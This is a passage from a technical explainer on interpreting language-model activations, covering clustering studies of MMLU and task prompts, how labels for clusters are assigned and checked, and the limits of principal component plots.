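|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.25 | 0.82 | below 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.35–0.40 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | below 0.18 | 0.63 | below 0.05 | 0.2 |

The clusters matched subjects best in the early layers. At layer 4 of Llama3-8B, with five examples in the prompt, the algorithm found 77 clusters, and in 75 of them more than 80% of the questions came from one subject. The number of subjects, 57, was not an input to the algorithm. Doimo and colleagues also treated two clusters as similar if the saddle between them was dense, and merged similar ones step by step into a tree. Related subjects ended up close together in the tree, with medicine near biology, and mathematics near physics and chemistry.

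This structure changed about halfway through the network. After layer 16 of Llama3-8B, the number of clusters fell to between 10 and 20. In these layers of the fine-tuned version, four or five large clusters contained more than 70% of the questions, grouped mostly by answer letter. Fine-tuning changed the later layers more than the early ones. A second set of about 6,700 questions, mostly on science, gave similar results in Llama3-8B, with an ARI above 0.8 for subject and about 0.15 for answer letter.

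How weak an ARI of 0.25 is depends on which letters the clusters should match. The paper's main text refers to the MMLU answers, while an appendix refers to the letters that the model predicted. Suppose that a model answers 65% of questions correctly, as the fine-tuned Llama3-8B did, and groups its activations perfectly by the letter it is about to give. If its errors are spread evenly, the ARI with the *correct* letters would be only 0.28, so 0.25 would be close to the highest value one could expect.

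Clustering can miss much of the information in a layer, as it did for Llama3-8B with five examples. The model was about as accurate as the fine-tuned version, so its last layers must have contained the answer letter in a form that the output step could use. Yet the ARI between its clusters and the letter stayed below 0.05. Doimo and colleagues explain that activations can lie on the correct side of a decision boundary without forming separate peaks, especially when the model is unsure and many activations lie close to the boundary. In the 70B model, clusters by letter appeared without fine-tuning. Between layers 40 and 77, about 80% of the questions fell into five large clusters, and in four of these, more than 90% of the questions shared a letter.

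### How reliable are these peaks?

A finite sample always has some random bumps in density, so Doimo and colleagues merged two clusters unless a t-test on log densities showed that the peak was denser than the saddle. They set the threshold at *Z* = 1.6 standard errors. With 16 neighbours, a density estimate is uncertain by about 25%, so a peak must be roughly twice as dense as the saddle for the clusters to stay separate. For one comparison chosen in advance, this threshold would give a false-positive rate of about 5%, but the algorithm makes many comparisons and starts from the highest points it can find. Some of the 77 clusters may therefore be due to chance. The overall pattern is more reliable, because the subject clusters remained fairly stable when the researchers lowered the threshold to 0 and raised it to 4.

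Intrinsic dimension is a more serious limit, because local density is harder to estimate when the dimension is high. In Llama3-8B, it rose from about 2.5 after the first attention block to a maximum near layer 16, where it was about 14 without examples, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. If 9,181 points were spread evenly through a ball, the 16 nearest neighbours of a point at the centre would lie within 8% of the ball's radius in 2.5 dimensions, 68% in 16.5 dimensions and 74% in 21. In the two higher dimensions, the "local" density is therefore averaged over a region more than two-thirds as wide as the whole ball. Doimo and colleagues cite evidence that such estimates can be reliable up to 15 or 20 dimensions, depending on the data, and most of their layers were below 16. The estimates are least certain in the layers around the transition, so the study gives better evidence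 for the early and late clusters than for what happens between them.

The subject clusters also have a possible confound. The researchers drew the solved examples from a set with five questions per subject, and apparently gave each question the five from its own subject. If so, all five-example prompts on anatomy contain the same five anatomy questions, and those on law contain a different five. Clusters based on this shared text would match subject very well. Doimo and colleagues conclude that examples help the model identify the subject earlier and more accurately. That may be true, but giving every question the same examples would test it better.

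### Clusters by task

A prompt's vocabulary often reveals its subject. In *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, Wu and Varshney (2025) studied the task a prompt requests, using artificial prompts whose words alone would not reveal it. Each of the 50 tasks was a small table that paired input symbols with output symbols. The instructions were strings of symbols generated from patterns, with up to six quite different patterns per task. They also made hard examples by replacing one word in an instruction so that it requested another task.

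Wu and Varshney trained a six-layer transformer on these prompts and ran k-means on its activations throughout training. The clusters matched the tasks more closely as training progressed, and the match was generally better in higher layers. Different patterns for the same task ended up together, while most hard examples separated from their original instructions. The model must have learned this grouping, since similarity between instructions would have produced the opposite result. Within the task clusters, they also found smaller clusters for the individual patterns.

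Their evidence from ordinary language models is weaker. They took 16 tasks, such as translating a French word or naming a country's capital, and had ChatGPT rewrite each instruction in 50 ways. In five open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, the ARI between the clusters and three task categories (translation, grammar and vocabulary, and knowledge) was between 0.70 and 0.87. Instructions in the same category share many words, so the clusters may partly reflect wording. With the original task descriptions as labels, the ARI fell to between 0.29 and 0.49.

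Several choices also favoured high scores. Wu and Varshney gave k-means the true number of groups and reported only the layer that best matched the three categories. They also compressed the activations with t-SNE first when this improved the clustering, although t-SNE can exaggerate the separation between groups. All of these choices require the labels, which someone searching for an unknown variable would not have.

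### The most prominent variable wins

K-means with two clusters searches for the split that removes the most squared distance, so it tends to follow the variable that moves the activations furthest, which may not be the one the researcher is looking for. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed how easily this can happen.

In one study, researchers examined methods that search a model's activations for knowledge without using labels. The methods use *contrast pairs*, which are two copies of a prompt that end in opposite answers. For a film review, one copy said the sentiment was positive and the other said it was negative. The researchers ran both copies through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and read the activations at layer 30 of 80. They subtracted the average activation of the "positive" copies from the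 activation of each one, and did the same for the "negative" copies, so that the clusters would not mainly reflect which word came last. K-means with two clusters then separated the positive reviews from the negative ones quite accurately.

Next, the researchers added a random word to the end of every prompt, "Banana" for half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. The accuracy of k-means on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance, and its clusters closely matched the added words instead. A method based on the leading principal component failed in the same way. Logistic regression trained with labels could still find the sentiment, so it was still in the activations.

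The principal-component method used the difference between the two copies of each prompt. Both copies ended with the same added word, so the subtraction cancelled any fixed shift from "Banana". The final word must therefore have changed how the model represented "positive" and "negative", which is an interaction. Subtracting matched prompts removes a variable's main effect but can leave enough of its interaction to dominate the clusters.

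A more realistic distraction had the same effect. Farquhar and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that Alice, an expert, thought the review was positive or negative, choosing her opinion at random. The clusters then separated the prompts by Alice's opinion instead of by the review's sentiment. The researchers point out that the clusters might only reflect whether her word and the final word of the prompt were the same, so the result does not prove that the model represents what Alice believes.

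K-means was more robust when the prompt only implied Alice's opinion. In another experiment, the prompt said she always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and k-means still mostly recovered the correct topics. But a plot of the activations showed four groups, one for each combination of topic and Alice's answer, so a slightly different prompt or algorithm might have led to clusters based on her answers instead. Ordinary changes in wording also affected the results. In Chinchilla, an instruction to interpret questions literally noticeably raised the accuracy of k-means on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

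One might hope to solve the problem by searching for a property that only knowledge has. *Contrast-consistent search*, a method by Burns and colleagues, trains a probe *p* so that its probabilities for the two copies, $x^+$ and $x^-$, add up to 1 and are not both near 0.5. For each pair, it minimises

$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies this condition perfectly. Let *h* be 1 for reviews with "Banana" and 0 for those with "Shed". Setting $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ makes both terms zero. In the experiment with added words, many runs of this method also found the words instead of the sentiment.

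A researcher who knows the dominant variable can remove it before clustering. If the researcher subtracts each format's average from that format's share of the twelve activations, as in vary-one analysis, k-means with two clusters separates the topics. Clustering each format separately has a similar effect and also removes the format's interactions. Either way, the researcher first has to recognise the dominant variable by working out what the prompts in each of the original clusters have in common.

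### Are there clusters at all?

K-means returns *k* clusters even when the data form a single cloud. If activations follow a normal distribution along an axis, splitting them at the mean accounts for 64% of their variance and gives a silhouette score of about 0.55, which could be mistaken for evidence of two groups. A researcher can check for this by clustering artificial activations drawn from a single normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. If the artificial activations score equally well, the real scores are not evidence of separate groups.

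The researcher can also check whether the clusters are stable by drawing two random samples of the prompts, clustering each one, and computing the ARI between the two results on the prompts that both samples contain. Clusters that change from sample to sample are not worth interpreting. As with training and test sets, all versions of one question should stay together, because near-duplicates can otherwise make the clusters look more stable than they are. Even stable clusters may not be separate groups. If a single cloud is much longer in one direction than in the others, k-means will cut it across the middle in almost every sample.

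Even real, stable clusters may not come from anything the model has learned. Attention gives each token a weighted average of information from other tokens, which can pull their vectors together. Geshkovski and colleagues proved that in a simplified transformer without learned weights, all tokens in a prompt would eventually merge into a single point and can form temporary clusters on the way.

*Part 1*, the first of a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, tested this theory on real models by measuring what share of token pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In GPT-2 Large, the share levelled off at around 0.75 with random weights but stayed between about 0.01 and 0.16 with trained ones. In ALBERT, a model that applies one layer repeatedly, the share reached 1 by about the third layer with random weights, while in the trained base model it was still near 0 at the normal depth of 12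 layers. Training kept the token vectors apart in these two models, but those in the trained GPT-2 Small still bunched together strongly. When nearly all vectors point the same way, a clustering algorithm may be grouping them only by rounding errors, so the post leaves such layers out of several of its analyses.

These were clusters of tokens within one prompt, and clusters of prompts could behave differently. Wu and Varshney's experiment on prompts allows a comparison with an untrained model, because their small transformer started from random weights. During training, the clusters came to match the task more closely in the higher layers but hardly changed in this respect at the input embeddings, so most of the match in the higher layers can't have come from the architecture or the words alone. The same comparison would help with the MMLU clusters. If Llama3-8B with random weights also grouped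 the five-example prompts by subject, the examples they share could explain much of the ARI of 0.82.

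## How are clusters labelled, and how is a label checked?

A clustering algorithm returns numbered groups, with no description of what the members of each group have in common. Any label is a hypothesis, and it can be wrong even if the cluster is real. Researchers label clusters by matching them to existing tags, asking people, reading the examples nearest the centre, or having a language model write a description. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from clusters of words in context, but the methods work the same way for whole prompts.

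### Matching clusters to existing tags

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, ran 250,000 news sentences through the 12-layer BERT-base. They dropped function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times, which left about 210,000 word occurrences. They grouped each layer's activations into 1,000 clusters with Ward's method, choosing that number by trial because silhouette scores had proved unreliable.

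A cluster matched a tag if at least 90% of its words carried that tag. In the last layer, 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech and 23% matched a pattern of capitalisation. Fewer than 10% matched any one of the other kinds of tag, such as semantic categories. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the parts of speech into nine broader ones, the share of clusters that matched one rose from 30% to 50%. For example, a cluster that mixes past-tense and present-tense verbs matches "verb" but no specific verb tag.

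This method takes little effort and is repeatable, but it can only find variables that are already on the list. It also depends on accurate tags. Dalvi and colleagues got several kinds of tag from classifiers built on BERT, and errors by those classifiers can push a good cluster below 90%.

A purity threshold also doesn't account for how common a tag is. Suppose a cluster contains ten prompts drawn at random. If half of all prompts are about law, the chance that at least nine of the ten are about law is about 1%. If 80% of all prompts are about law, the chance is 38%. A researcher should therefore compare the number of matches with the number for random clusters of the same sizes.

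Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, applied the 90% rule to every layer of seven models, in a framework they call ConceptX. The share of clusters that matched at least one tag ranged from 43.6% in XLNet to 72.4% in XLM-R. (Their printed formula divides by the number of words with the tag instead of by cluster size. That must be a slip, since a cluster of a few hundred words can't contain 90% of all nouns.)

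XLM-R is a multilingual model whose tokenizer cuts words into many small pieces, and many of its clusters matched a tag only because their words shared a string of letters. Its high figure therefore doesn't mean that it represents more information about language.

### Asking people

Dalvi and colleagues also had three annotators examine 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer. The annotators saw the words with the sentences they came from, and judged whether each cluster was meaningful and whether it could be combined with its neighbour in the tree to form a meaningful group. They could answer yes, no or don't know. If they answered yes, they picked an existing label or wrote a new one.

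The annotators found 243 of the 279 clusters (87.1%) and 142 of the 187 pairs (75.9%) meaningful, so people could make sense of many clusters that matched no tag. For example, two neighbouring clusters contained decimal numbers, but one held percentages and the other amounts of money, a difference that part-of-speech tags don't capture. Another cluster grouped "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny" with "mothers" and "granny", which suggests that BERT associates these jobs with women.

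The 87.1% is high partly because a cluster counted as meaningful if its words shared any relation of meaning, grammar, spelling or position in the sentence. With so many possible relations, an annotator who looks hard can often find one.

What annotators see also influences their labels. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) describes the annotation platform, which shows each cluster as a word cloud with frequent words in larger type, along with example sentences, a web search and, where a tag matches, an automatic label. The large words can dominate an annotator's impression, and annotators who see an automatic label such as "noun" may stop looking for a more specific one. Annotators in the BERT study also saw the labels from earlier rounds, which kept the wording consistent but may have led them to force a cluster into an existing label.

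Some clusters make sense only to people who know the subject. For clusters from models of program code, *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) relied on senior computer science students with Java experience.

### Reading the nearest examples

A quicker way is to read the prompts closest to the cluster's centre and name what they share. These are the most typical members, so the pattern is easy to see, but the label may not fit prompts near the edge. If the ten prompts nearest the centre are all about contracts, a researcher may label the cluster "contract law" even though it also covers crime and tax.

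Nearby examples also don't show what distinguishes a cluster from the rest of the data. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into thousands of regions. Annotators then compared an activation's ten nearest neighbours with the ten farthest points in the same region. They counted the activation's position within the region as interpretable only if the neighbours shared a concept that was absent or much weaker among the distant points. This rules out labels such as "English text" that fit everything.

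A label can pass this test and still be too broad, because the farthest points are easy to tell apart from the cluster. Shafran and colleagues also asked GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, to compare each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours. For 61% of the regions, at least one neighbour had the same theme. A labeller who sees examples from the adjacent clusters is more likely to find what sets a cluster apart.

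### Descriptions written by a language model

People can't label tens of thousands of clusters, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. In *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) gave ChatGPT the words in each cluster and asked for a short label. They published 39,000 labelled clusters from several models.

To check ChatGPT's labels, the researchers used clusters that people had already annotated in the BERT study. Human raters found 90.7% of the labels acceptable. They called 75.1% of the acceptable labels accurate and the rest imprecise, so about two thirds of all the labels were accurate. In 75.5% of cases, the raters considered ChatGPT's label at least as good as the human one.

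The two sets of labels differed in kind, although they described the same clusters:

| Kind of label | Human annotators | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 68.4% | 85.5% |
| Spelling and other surface features | 16.7% | 1.1% |
| No interpretation | 9.7% | 3.3% |

ChatGPT tended to label clusters by meaning even when the words had no shared meaning. It labelled a cluster of third-person singular verbs "Actions/Events in News Articles", for example. Someone who counted these labels would conclude that BERT groups words almost entirely by meaning, partly because ChatGPT favours such labels.

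Other errors came from missing context. ChatGPT labelled a cluster of cricket scores "Numerical Data", but labelled it correctly when Mousi and colleagues added ten sentences containing the scores. In ten cases, a content filter blocked the request, including one for a cluster of words about crime and assault.

Giving the labelling model more information can prevent some of these mistakes. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) gives it a cluster's most frequent tokens, four contexts and the ten most frequent predictions for the next token. The predictions can show that a cluster depends on what the studied model is about to output rather than on the text it has just processed. The paper treats the labels as hypotheses and does not use them in the measurements used to find clusters.

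In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT how an input related to a cluster, but didn't reveal the classifier's prediction or the correct answer. Otherwise, ChatGPT could have written a description to fit the answer.

Even with good prompts, a description is only one of several that could have been generated. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, warn that descriptions change with the wording of the prompt and the model that writes them, and that they are often too broad. Human ratings may not catch labels that are too broad. QCRI's *Annotation Instructions Tutorial* asks raters whether a label meaningfully describes the group, and a rater could approve a label like "words" even though it would describe every group.

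### Can a judge tell a cluster from a decoy?

Researchers can also test a cluster without using its label, by checking whether its members have anything recognisable in common. A study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, used nearly 25 million activations from layer 20, one for each token in a large collection of documents. The researchers used k-means to split a sample of these activations into 64 clusters, then repeatedly split clusters in two until they had 2,048.

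In each of 500 trials, a language model judge compared two sets of 20 text snippets, with one token highlighted in each snippet. One set contained the 20 snippets nearest the centre of a single cluster. The other was a decoy with one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. The judge picked the real cluster about 97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It did almost as well with 64 clusters as with 2,048.

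This is good evidence that the centres of these clusters are coherent. It can't show that a label is right, because the judge never saw one. If every highlighted token in the real set is the word "in", the judge can succeed without knowing why these occurrences were grouped together. The study found several clusters for "in", including one for medical texts and one for the start of a sentence, and decoys from 20 random clusters don't test whether anyone can tell these apart.

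The test also provides little evidence about most of a cluster's members. With 64 clusters, each had around 161,000 candidate snippets, so the judge saw roughly the top 0.01%. The test doesn't show that Qwen uses the grouping either, since activations could group by word just because the residual stream starts from each token's embedding.

### One cluster, two labels

A coherent cluster can still have several labels that fit equally well. Suppose that a researcher collects 200 prompts in which law questions are mostly multiple-choice and cooking questions mostly free-form. One cluster contains 100 of them:

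| | In the cluster | Not in the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| **Law, multiple choice** | 90 | 0 |
| **Law, free-form** | 5 | 5 |
| **Cooking, multiple choice** | 5 | 5 |
| **Cooking, free-form** | 0 | 90 |

In the cluster, 95% of prompts are about law and 95% are multiple choice, so the labels "law" and "multiple choice" both pass a 90% threshold. Each label also correctly predicts whether a prompt is in the cluster for 190 of the 200 prompts. The label "multiple-choice law questions" is equally accurate, since it misses ten members but includes no outsiders. More prompts with the same correlation between law and multiple choice would not show which of the three labels is right.

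To check whether a cluster of multiple-choice law prompts should be labelled by topic, format or both, a researcher could write 50 prompts for each combination of topic and format and assign each prompt's activation to the nearest existing cluster. If the multiple-choice cooking prompts join the cluster and the free-form law prompts don't, the label should be "multiple choice". If only the multiple-choice law prompts join, the label has to mention both topic and format.

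Sajjad and colleagues found that more than 98% of the clusters that matched a capitalisation pattern also consisted of named entities, such as people and places, so both labels fit. Testing lower-case names and capitalised ordinary words could show which property matters more.

### Predicting membership from the label

A useful label should let someone who has never seen the activations predict which new prompts belong to the cluster. The researcher can test this as follows:

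1. Split the prompts in half, keeping all versions of a question together.
2. Cluster the first half and write the labels from it.
3. Assign the activations of the second half to the existing clusters.
4. Show a judge only the text of these prompts and the labels, and ask which cluster each prompt belongs to.
5. Compare the judge's answers with the assignments.

*Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) tested labels for 64 clusters of texts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, wrote each label from the texts nearest the cluster's centre and counterexamples from neighbouring clusters. Each label had a title, a description, and criteria for what to include and exclude. A judge then sorted held-out texts by these labels and chose the right cluster 56% of the time, against 1.6% by chance.

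The labels clearly contain information, but the judge got 44% of the answers wrong, and the cause isn't clear from the overall figure. The labels may be vague, or the clusters may overlap so much that no label could separate them. Researchers can test this by giving the judge example texts from each cluster instead of the labels. If its accuracy rises sharply, the labels are the main problem.

Step 3 can introduce its own errors. Dalvi and colleagues first assigned new words to the cluster with the nearest centre, but this worked badly because the clusters had irregular shapes. They switched to logistic regression, which reached a precision of 75% on held-out data. If a quarter of the assignments are wrong, even a perfect label will often appear to fail.

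When researchers check a label, the prompts outside the cluster matter as much as those inside it. For example, a cluster might contain only multiple-choice law questions but be labelled "law questions". On a test with 50 members and 50 free-form cooking questions, using the label to predict membership would give 100% accuracy. Adding 50 free-form law questions would lower the accuracy to 67%, because the label wrongly includes them. These near misses have all but one of the cluster's properties, so they can reveal a property missing from the label. Neighbouring clusters are a good source of them.

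Mousi and colleagues trained probes to recognise the words of labelled clusters, and the probes in their published sample reached accuracies of 94% to 100%. These accuracies do not show whether the labels are correct. The probes were given the activations that had determined the clusters, and never the wording of the labels, so changing a label from "Tennis players' names" to "Kitchen equipment" would not have changed the accuracy.

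Researchers also use prediction to check descriptions of single neurons. In work by Bills and colleagues, reported by Feldhus and Kopf, GPT-4 predicted a neuron's activation on each token from a description of that neuron. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had descriptions that scored 0.8 or higher, where 1 is perfect. Feldhus and Kopf caution that a high score may reflect GPT-4's skill at spotting patterns. The same could happen with clusters if the judge guesses from the test prompts which groups are likely.

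### Agreement between labellers and "no label"

If two people look at the same cluster independently and describe it differently, at least one description is probably incomplete. Raw agreement can be misleading, though. Suppose that two annotators each call 87% of clusters meaningful. They would agree on 77% of clusters even if they answered at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

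Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If the two annotators agree on 90% of clusters and $p_e$ is 0.77, κ is (0.90 − 0.77)/(1 − 0.77), or about 0.56. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two annotators. In the BERT study, annotators judging whether a cluster was meaningful had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61.

Agreement usually drops when the question requires more interpretation. Mousi and colleagues' raters had a κ of 0.71 on whether a label was acceptable, but only about 0.3 on whether it was accurate. Shafran and colleagues' three raters agreed perfectly on whether regions were broad or narrow, but their average κ was 0.29 when they had to interpret the variation within a region. GPT-5-mini agreed with them somewhat more than they agreed with each other (κ = 0.44), but this doesn't make its answers correct, because labellers who share a bias, such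 as a preference for meaning over grammar, will make the same mistakes.

Kappa requires fixed categories, so it doesn't work directly for free-text descriptions such as "legal exams" and "questions about law". A researcher can instead have a judge decide which prompts in a new set fit each description, then measure how often the same prompts fit both.

Labellers also need the option of saying that no label fits a cluster. ChatGPT labelled 21 of 26 clusters that people had found uninterpretable. Mousi and colleagues count this as a success, and ChatGPT may well have recognised relations that the annotators missed. But the researchers asked it for the label that "best describes" the words and didn't mention that none might fit. Without testing the labels on new examples, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT found real relations or made them up.

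Letting labellers answer "no pattern" may not be enough. Shafran and colleagues offered that option, but neither people nor GPT-5-mini chose it often. Yu and colleagues' prompt asked *whether* there was a relation, and ChatGPT sometimes replied that there was none, mostly when the classifier had made a mistake. Most human evaluators found that reply unhelpful, even though it could have helped them notice the error.

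Researchers can check the labelling directly by mixing in fake clusters of randomly chosen prompts without telling the labellers. A figure like the 87.1% for BERT is impressive if the labellers find a pattern in 10% of the fakes, but means very little if they find one in 80%.

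## What does a principal component plot show and hide?

Seeing the activations makes it easier to judge a cluster or its label, but researchers can't plot 4,096 dimensions directly. They therefore often project the activations onto two directions and plot the result. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) chooses the directions along which the activations vary most. Because the projection is linear, researchers can work out exactly what it keeps. But the directions of greatest variance may have little to do with what the model computes, and some striking patterns in these plots also appear in random data.

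### From covariance to components

Take the activations $h_1, \dots, h_N$ of *N* prompts at one layer and subtract their mean *m*. The covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (h_i - m)(h_i - m)^\top$$

Its diagonal contains the variance of each of the *d* coordinates, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. For a direction *v* of length 1, the position of prompt *i* along *v* is $v \cdot (h_i - m)$. The variance of these positions is

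$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(v \cdot (h_i - m)\right)^2 = v^\top \Sigma v$$

PCA looks for the *v* that makes this as large as possible. Setting the derivative of $v^\top \Sigma v - \lambda(v^\top v - 1)$ to zero gives $\Sigma v = \lambda v$, so *v* has to be an eigenvector of Σ, and the variance along it is its eigenvalue λ. The first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$. The second is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. The *explained variance* of component *k* is its share of the total:

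$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

The share of variance a principal component plot explains depends on the number of prompts. Twelve centred activations span at most 11 dimensions, so 11 components always explain all of their variance. If the twelve activations were pure noise on 4,096 axes, each component would explain roughly a tenth of the variance, so a two-component plot would explain close to 20%. With 100,000 such activations, it would explain less than 0.1%.

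### What two components preserve

A two-component plot gives every prompt's exact position along two directions. Straight lines stay straight, and the average of a group lands at the average of its points. If a line in the plot separates multiple-choice from free-form prompts, a flat boundary separates the same prompts in the full space. Distances can shrink but never grow. With $z_{i1}$ and $z_{i2}$ for the coordinates of prompt *i* in the plot,

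$$\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 = (z_{i1} - z_{j1})^2 + (z_{i2} - z_{j2})^2 + r_{ij}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the squared distance in the remaining *d* − 2 directions. Two points that are far apart in the plot are therefore at least that far apart in the model, but two points that overlap may be far apart in a direction the plot leaves out. Averaged over all pairs, the plot keeps exactly the share of squared distance that its two components explain.

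A plot of the first two principal components keeps as much variance as any two-dimensional linear projection can, but PCA ignores labels and the model's output. When the example prompts differed only in format and topic, two components were enough to show both. Suppose the prompts also came in English and French, and language shifted the activations further than topic did, in a separate direction. Topic would drop to the third component, and the plot would mix law and cooking prompts completely.

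The axes are also hard to compare between layers. In *VisBERT*, van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2020) built a tool that plots the tokens of a question and its source text at each layer of BERT, using a separate PCA for every text and layer. In the four phases they describe, tokens first group by topic, then entities join their attributes, then the question joins the facts needed to answer it, and finally the answer moves away from everything else. But these phases only show which differences dominate the variance at each layer. A group that appears in the plot at layer 10 may already have existed at layer 5 along a third component. van Aken and colleagues note that the groups match those found by k-means, but this is weak support because k-means also tends to follow directions of high variance.

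### Attention and feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 and LLaMA

PCA worked well in the visualisation study from ICLR Blogposts, which ran passages from old books through GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. The researchers saved what each attention and feed-forward block in the middle layers adds to the residual stream. After they averaged over passages, the attention outputs occupied one region of the plot and the feed-forward outputs another, across many layers of both models. The split remained when they scaled all vectors to the same length, so it wasn't just a difference in length. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had documented this split before.

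A linear projection can't create a separation that isn't in the data it receives, so the plotting method didn't produce this finding. But the finding does depend on averaging outputs over 128 passages for GPT-2 and 64 for LLaMA, which would shrink independent differences between passages by factors of about 11 and 8. The PCA plot therefore shows that the average outputs differ, but individual outputs might still overlap. A nonlinear map of unaveraged outputs also showed two distinct regions, though such maps have their own errors.

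The same study shows why it can help to plot more than two components. The researchers averaged the residual stream over passages and layers, so that only token position varied, and plotted all 15 pairs of the first six components. In GPT-2, which uses learned position vectors, the positions formed regular curves in every pair. In LLaMA, which builds position into the attention calculation, the positions formed a clear pattern in the early components but a shapeless cloud in the later ones. Plotting only the first two components would have shown a pattern in both models and hidden this difference. The researchers couldn't tell whether LLaMA's pattern comes from its position method or from later tokens having more text to attend to.

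### Equal accuracy, unequal variance

A plot of two principal components can leave out half of what a network computes. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes a small network that computed two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones equally well, each through a separate output. The simple property was whether one particular entry was 1, and the highly nonlinear one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd.

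Lampinen and colleagues used each answer to predict the activations in the layer before the output. The easy answer explained over 50% of the variance, and the hard one explained around 5%. With such a gap, a plot of the first two principal components shows two clusters, one for each possible easy answer, with the hard answers mixed together in both. Someone who saw only this plot would conclude that the network does something very simple.

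The researchers then kept only the leading components of this layer and ran the rest of the network. With two components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly, but its answers to the hard question were at chance until at least four components were kept. When the network had to learn several easy questions, the hard answer appeared in even later components. The network still used this low-variance information. Moving the activations along the direction of the hard answer reversed that answer for every input without affecting the easy one, and it took a smaller push than reversing the easy answer did.

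Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The network learns to answer the easy question almost at once, and the variance of the easy answer keeps growing long afterwards, especially while the network is getting better at the hard question. Training on the hard question first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

A network can also reach the answer to a hard question in several ways. To work out whether exactly one of *X* and *Y* is true, it can combine "at least one" with "not both", or "*X* without *Y*" with "*Y* without *X*". Each way produces different activations, and the final answer alone explains only some of their variance. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured how much variance all possible patterns of the four hard inputs explained together. A large gap remained with this change alone, but it vanished when they also trained the network on the hard question first.

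How common a feature is also affects how much variance it explains. Features that were true for 10% of inputs explained less variance than equally difficult features that were true for 50%. This is partly because a yes-or-no feature that is true for a share *p* of inputs and shifts the activation by a distance δ contributes a variance of $p(1-p)\delta^2$. That is 0.25δ² for a feature true half the time and 0.09δ² for one true 10% of the time. A plot of mostly free-form prompts will therefore understate the effect of format.

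### Does the bias extend to transformers?

Lampinen and colleagues also found biases in transformers, but these biases didn't always favour the simplest feature. They trained encoder-decoder transformers, which process the input in one stack of layers and produce the output in another, to answer several questions about a string of letters. Just before the output, simpler features explained more variance, and so did features the model had to report earlier in its answer. At the end of the input stack, features that involved more letters tended to explain more variance.

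For strings of nested brackets, the results for the two stacks were nearly opposite. The type of the first bracket, the simplest feature, explained the most variance just before the output, while the maximum nesting depth explained the most at the end of the input stack. For English sentences from an artificial grammar, the number of values a feature could take seemed to matter. Which noun played a given role explained much more variance before the output than whether that noun was singular or plural.

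In image models, the direction of the bias depended on the task. ResNets that classified the colour, texture and shape of a single object represented shape most strongly, although colour was the easiest to learn. When each image had three objects and the questions also covered relations between them, colour and texture explained more variance than shape. So the leading components don't necessarily show the easiest variable or the most important one.

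These networks were all trained to output the features being studied, whereas a large language model learns from ordinary text, and nobody has a complete list of the variables it uses. The experiments show that a variable can be missing from the leading components even when a model computes it perfectly, but they don't show how often this happens in large language models.

### A few coordinates can fill the plot

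Variance can also be concentrated in a few of the model's own coordinates. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied the activations of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four older models with 768 coordinates each. In the later layers, one to five coordinates, called "rogue dimensions", had unusually large averages and variances. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180, while the rest averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

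The researchers calculated the cosine similarity of many pairs of tokens, removed the most influential coordinate, and calculated the similarities again. The new similarities explained less than 3% of the variance in the old ones in the last layer of XLNet, and less than 5% in layer 11 of BERT. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% with one coordinate removed and 23% with three removed. So a measure that seems to compare 768 numbers may in effect compare only one or a few of them. The analysis with ordinary distances, which a PCA plot approximates, led to similar conclusions.

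Centring removes a coordinate's large average but not its large variance. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 30, the other 767 each have a standard deviation of 1, and none are correlated. The large coordinate then accounts for 900/1,667, or 54%, of the variance, and the first principal component is almost exactly that coordinate.

Such a coordinate may have little effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. The coordinates that dominated the similarities didn't dominate the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. These coordinates were strongly correlated with a token's position and with punctuation. If prompt formats differ in their final punctuation, one such coordinate could be enough to separate them in the plot.

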